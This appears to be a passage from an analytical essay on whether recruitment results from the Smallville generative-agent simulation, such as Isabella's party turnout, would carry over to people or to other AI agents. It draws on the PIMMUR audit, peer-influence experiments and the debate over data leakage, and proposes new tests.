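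Comparing the original and no-relay versions would show how much of the recruiting Isabella did herself, which Park and colleagues' diagram leaves open. If about 13 agents still knew about the party when only Isabella could mention it, she would have done nearly all the recruiting.

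## Whether the results carry over to other agents and to people

Eighty runs of Isabella's party would reliably show how an invitation spreads through one town whose residents all run on the same language model, but most readers would want to apply the result elsewhere. Park and colleagues hoped to use their town to test theories about human society, and a company that runs hundreds of software agents might want to know whether those agents could recruit each other.

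Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that the agents' behaviour is believable, that it predicts how people recruit, and that it predicts how other AI agents recruit.

### Why believability is not enough

Evaluators preferred the full agents' interview answers to those of human crowdworkers, which is good evidence that the agents are believable. But it is also a reason not to treat the ranking as a measure of human likeness, since the humans should have done best on such a measure. An evaluator can judge whether an answer suits Klaus and reads well, but would need data about real parties to judge whether five out of twelve invited guests is a realistic turnout.

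A model can also predict an outcome without being believable. Itkin's stand-ins for the residents have no names and never speak, yet their attendance came close to the published figure. Conversely, *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that dialogue in simulations with talkative agents produces a lot of text but little insight into social dynamics. It also argues that these simulations lack the adjustable settings of ordinary models, which leaves them "closer to a stage play than to a simulation".

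That criticism is too harsh on Smallville, because the cafe emptied when Choi and colleagues changed one article. It is fair about the dialogue, because even if Maria's invitation to Klaus may sound just like a student's, it doesn't show how many students would have asked.

Whether the results carry over to other AI agents doesn't depend on how closely the agents resemble people. A team of coding agents could behave nothing like people and still respond to a request much as Smallville's residents do, because both run on similar models.

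### The case for simulating people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that language models could eventually stand in for human research subjects. They cite three results in particular. GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average treatment effects across 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, after an adjustment for measurement error. A Llama model trained further on data from 160 experiments outperformed existing models of human cognition. A team led by Park built simulations of 1,052 people from interview transcripts, and these predicted each person's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

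These impressive results concern individuals who answer questions or make choices in an experiment. Attendance at a party also depends on a chain of events between individuals, and errors multiply along it. Suppose a simulation overstates each of four chances by 10 per cent: that a host tells someone, and that the guest remembers, wants to come and makes a plan. It will then predict 46 per cent too many guests (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), although no single step looks far wrong.

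Anthis and colleagues list five obstacles to simulating people with language models. Simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some social groups, try too hard to please, reach humanlike answers by non-human means, and may fail in situations unlike those in existing data. One example of the lack of variety comes from a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Each player receives the points they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one point less than the other player. Language models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied much more and had a median of 17.

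For simulations of recruitment, the most important obstacle is predicting turnout in new settings, because no one needs a simulation to reproduce attendance that has already been recorded. *General Social Agents* (2025) points out that splitting one dataset into training and test sets can't reliably identify the agents that will predict well elsewhere. It proposes testing agents on human data from related but distinct settings. For a simulated town, this could mean fitting the agents to turnout at one kind of event and then predicting turnout at another.

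For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies, in which finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. In Smallville, for example, four guests were interested in the party but made no plan to attend. A study of real invitations could measure how many people who say yes have put the event in their diary by that evening.

### Six conditions for conclusions about people

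*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six conditions that a simulation should meet before researchers use it to draw conclusions about human society. The conditions' initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | What it requires | Isabella's party |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | Met, with 25 separate descriptions |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to summary figures from the researchers | Met |
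| Memory | Agents keep what they learn and update it | Met |
| Minimal control | The prompts don't push agents towards the result | Depends on the claim |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | Not tested |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data about people | Not met |

The team behind the principles audited 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91.1 per cent broke at least one principle. Only 14 studies met all six. The category closest to Smallville, open-ended agent societies, contained ten studies. All of those that reported enough detail met the principles on profile, interaction and memory, but none met the one on realism.

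The team then repeated five published experiments with the principles enforced, and four of the findings weakened or changed. The team had picked experiments that broke either minimal control or unawareness, so four out of five is not an estimate for the whole field.

Two of them concern minimal control. In a study of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news by the end fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In a version of the telephone game, where 15 agents pass a message along a chain, the original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible. When the team removed this request, the message drifted from its original meaning faster. The details of a party invitation could drift in the same way as agents pass it on.

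Another experiment tested whether groups of three agents settle into "balanced" relationships, as when two friends share an enemy. In the original version, the prompt stated who liked whom, and 61 per cent of the groups ended in balance. The share fell to 34 per cent when the agents had personalities and had to work out each other's relationships from conversation. Conversation by itself made almost no difference. Giving the agents personalities lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and concealing the theory behind the experiment lowered it by 26. None of the five reruns isolated the effect of memory.

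The finding about how networks grow did hold up. Newcomers to a group of 300 chose friends after chatting with every member, without seeing how many friends each one had. A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest, as in the original study. This gives some reason to expect well-connected agents like Isabella to appear in other simulated towns, even if nobody designs them to be well connected.

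If a result changes when researchers enforce the principles, it depended on the set-up, but the new result isn't necessarily closer to human behaviour. People do have confirmation bias. Without the instruction, the agents that rejected the fake news often mentioned the need for independent verification. They may resemble a typical person reading the news less than the credulous agents did.

Minimal control is the difficult criterion to apply to the party. Under the audit, an instruction is a violation if the simulation would run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. Isabella's intention to hold a party is a violation if the claim is that agents organise parties on their own, but not if the question is how news spreads from a host who wants guests, because researchers may write in the factor they are studying.

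Realism has no such way out. None of the teams that ran the party compared it with a party held by people.

### Five guests for the wrong reasons

Even if a human party also drew five guests, that would be only weak evidence that Smallville's results carry over to people. The cooperation game in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* illustrates the problem, because hundreds of people had played it before the agents did. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 10. If neither did, both got nothing.

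The researchers had nine language models play the same game and kept the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human level. The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. This match is partly due to selection, since the other models behaved quite differently. The match was also weaker for individual players.

| Players on a regular grid | People | Agents |
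|---|---|---|
| Average share of cooperative moves | 37% | 29% |
| Standard deviation between players | 17 points | 7 points |

The agents varied less than people and also followed different rules. People's choices depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on their own last move. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way to people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the variation closer to that of people in most settings, but didn't make the agents' rules match people's.

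A guest count could hide the same kind of mismatch. The human town in this table is invented.

| | Heard | Interested | Came | Guests if everyone interested came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | 12 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| A human town | 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Both towns have five guests because the agents' easy agreement and poor planning cancel out in the total. A reminder on the morning of the party could add four guests in Smallville but only one among the people. A researcher who compared only attendance would therefore call the simulation accurate, yet anyone who used it to decide whether to send reminders could overestimate their effect.

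Agents and people could also differ in who comes to a party. The same five agents came to all three of Choi and colleagues' parties without an article. Human neighbours may be just as regular, or a different few may come each time, and average attendance could be the same either way. Researchers would need guest lists from a series of human parties to find out.

### A newer model, another memory, real work

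A finding about recruitment between AI agents can be correct even if the agents are nothing like people. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves, and Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not just as models of human ones. For such a finding to carry over, the agents in the sandbox have to resemble the agents it is about, which may run on a different model, have a different kind of memory and have work to do.

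Changing only the language model can change a simulation's results considerably. EconAgent, one of the simulations that Itkin replaced with cheaper stand-ins, models an economy whose households choose each month whether to work and how much to spend. The published version had a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation. A DeepSeek model prompted to reason before each choice gave −0.67, but related models with the same prompt gave −0.78 and −0.84. Without the reasoning step, the correlation was −0.43, or +0.04 when the prompt described inflation in more dramatic words.

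Itkin also estimated the size of the largest group that can reach a consensus when each agent sees a list of the others' opinions. For GPT-4o, the limit was about 900 agents. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had no limit, because it counted the opinions correctly however long the list was. GPT-4o also had no limit when Itkin gave it the totals instead of the list.

Broader patterns carried over better. Itkin refitted the agents' responses 13 times, using models from five companies, to test predictions about when individual misperceptions average out across a population. The core predictions held in 12 of the 13 cases. By analogy, the finding that an invitation's reach depends on who can talk to whom has a fair chance of holding for other models, but the count of 13 agents who knew of the invitation is very unlikely to recur.

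Experiments on peer influence suggest which agents would be easiest to recruit. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had an agent answer a multiple-choice question, then showed it another agent's answer and let it switch. It switched 48 per cent of the time on average when the other agent's answer was the one it had rated second best, and 29 per cent of the time when that answer was the one it had rated worst.

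The subject of the question made a larger difference. For the same second-best option, agents switched on 69 per cent of the questions in a survey of world opinion but only 9 per cent of a set of science questions. They switched most when they were unsure of their own answer and rated the other agent's answer as likely. An agent with no settled view on school clubs or tax rates should therefore be fairly easy to win over, and much easier than one whose task gives it a definite answer.

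In further tests with several peers, Cho and colleagues found that agents switched answers more often when they saw the dissenting answers first, and most often when the peers gave reasons. But the peers' answers were simply written into the prompt. This was the fourth of the findings to weaken under the PIMMUR principles, as GPT-4o-mini followed its peers less when it had to infer their opinions from a conversation. Switching rates from scripted peers may therefore overstate how often a recruiter can persuade agents by talking to them.

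Cho and colleagues' agents also had no memory beyond the prompt. Itkin, again with a DeepSeek model, measured how remembering earlier conversations affects an agent's attitudes. With a history of those conversations in the prompt, the agent moved 27 per cent of the way towards the latest speaker's position. A separate estimate that ignored history put this at about 42 per cent. The last few conversations still had some influence, and older ones had almost none. If the same is true of other models, a single sermon should have less effect on an agent whose software retrieves its recent conversations than on one without that memory.

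An agent with a tool such as email can write to everyone at once, so an invitation's reach would depend much less on how many agents the sender meets than it did in Smallville. Having more tools doesn't make it easier to predict one model's behaviour from another's. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Emergence World, a town of ten agents that each have more than 120 simulated tools. The Grok population died out within four days, while the Gemini population, which had the same start, survived all 15 days.

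Having work to do may matter more than having tools, because it gives an agent a reason to refuse. A Smallville guest gives up very little by going to a party, but an agent that tests software for its user could delay that job by helping another agent. Lee and colleagues want agents in a society to have objectives they can pursue even when these conflict with other agents' goals, and they want researchers to turn such properties into adjustable settings. For recruitment, the setting could be how much an agent gives up by agreeing. Researchers could have Isabella ask Maria for help when Maria is free, has homework or has an exam, and record when Maria starts to refuse. A company would learn more about its own agents from that point than from Maria's agreement on a free afternoon.

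### Completing a familiar story

Even if the agents recruited each other exactly as people do, the model may only be reproducing a story from its training data. The original run can't have copied Smallville, because OpenAI had trained the model behind it before the paper existed. Later runs might have, as the code has been public since 2023 and the re-runs kept Isabella, her cafe and the Valentine's party. Itkin, who had a language model classify Smallville from a neutral description, concedes that the model's training data may have included the published system. Every model, including the first, was also trained on descriptions of parties, in which hosts invite people, guests bring friends and everyone arrives at about the same time.

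Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* to a different experiment, in which pairs of agents from a larger population repeatedly chose a name and earned points if their choices matched. The population eventually settled on one name, apparently without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 language models and asked what they resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents could have been forming a convention or reproducing what they had read about how conventions form, and the outcome would look the same.

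The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked the models how many players there were, the models always answered two, so they had not recognised the population experiment. The models recommended sticking to the first successful name, which would have left different pairs using different names and prevented a general consensus. A small group of agents committed to another name could also overturn an established one, which should not have happened if the models were just reproducing a known outcome. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned its convention without any such group.

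The reply is convincing for the naming game, but it does little to defend the Smallville party result. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose their game because nothing in the literature specifies which name should win. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People's behaviour in that game is well known, and in informal tests most models reported basing their choices on published results. The party is closer to the ultimatum game, because how parties usually go is also well known.

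Models often recognise the experiments they are given, at least in research settings. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models identified the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65 per cent of cases. But recognising an experiment doesn't always help a model reproduce its result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested agents on a well-known finding about when people call a side effect intentional. One model named the source in every run and another in only 5 per cent of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. Across the benchmark, agents were worst at reproducing the most famous experiments.

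*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compared textbook versions of classic psychology experiments with versions that had the same structure but invented content. One experiment tested conformity by having scripted peers give a wrong answer. The five effects it studied each behaved differently. For example, one appeared only when the prompt named the effect, while another appeared either way. So results from other experiments can't establish whether the party results carry over.

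The re-runs of Smallville provide a little evidence that the model was not simply recalling the published party, because Isabella postponed it in two of the three swine flu runs. But cancelling gatherings during an epidemic is also a familiar story, especially since 2020, so the model may have been repeating that instead. The coffee tasting to which Isabella invited nobody is better evidence, because it differs from both the published run and how hosts usually behave in stories.

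How much the objection matters depends on the claim. People also know how parties go, which is partly why they turn up on time. As a human parallel, Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes their textbooks predict. Familiarity becomes a problem for predictions about people when the simulation can only repeat what people have already written about. It is less of a problem for predictions about other AI agents, since they have read the same stories, but those predictions are limited to situations where the agents would recognise the story.

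A test would need an event that doesn't follow a familiar story. Barrie and Törnberg warn that models can recognise a situation's structure even when the wording has changed, so the invented event should include a rule that contradicts what happens at parties. For example, Isabella might want people to drop marked stones into the north well at the sixth bell, but the ceremony fails if more than four people come, and each person who hears of it may tell only one other.

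| Version | What a change from the version above would suggest |
|---|---|
| The Valentine's party as published | |
| The same party with new names, a new town and a new date | The model was drawing on Smallville |
| The stone ceremony, open to all | The model was drawing on stories about parties |
| The stone ceremony, with the limits | The agents can act on an invitation's actual terms |

In the last version, a crowd of ten at the well would suggest that the agents were following the usual story of a gathering. Researchers would first have to check that the limits were in the agents' prompts when they told others and made their plans, because an agent that had lost the details might behave the same way.

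Separating the guests' willingness from the host's persuasiveness would also help. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does something similar for bargaining by presenting every model with the same fixed series of offers, so that a model's readiness to accept doesn't depend on what other agents propose. Every guest could likewise receive the same series of invitations, in the same words.

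*The PIMMUR Principles* suggests a further check using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, which its developers describe as a language model from 1930. The training texts of such a model can't mention Smallville, but they certainly mention parties. The model may be too weak to run a whole town, but it could at least answer the invitations. People could also take part in the stone ceremony, in an online version of the town. Their choices would provide a human comparison, which the Valentine's party has never had, for an event new to both them and the agents.
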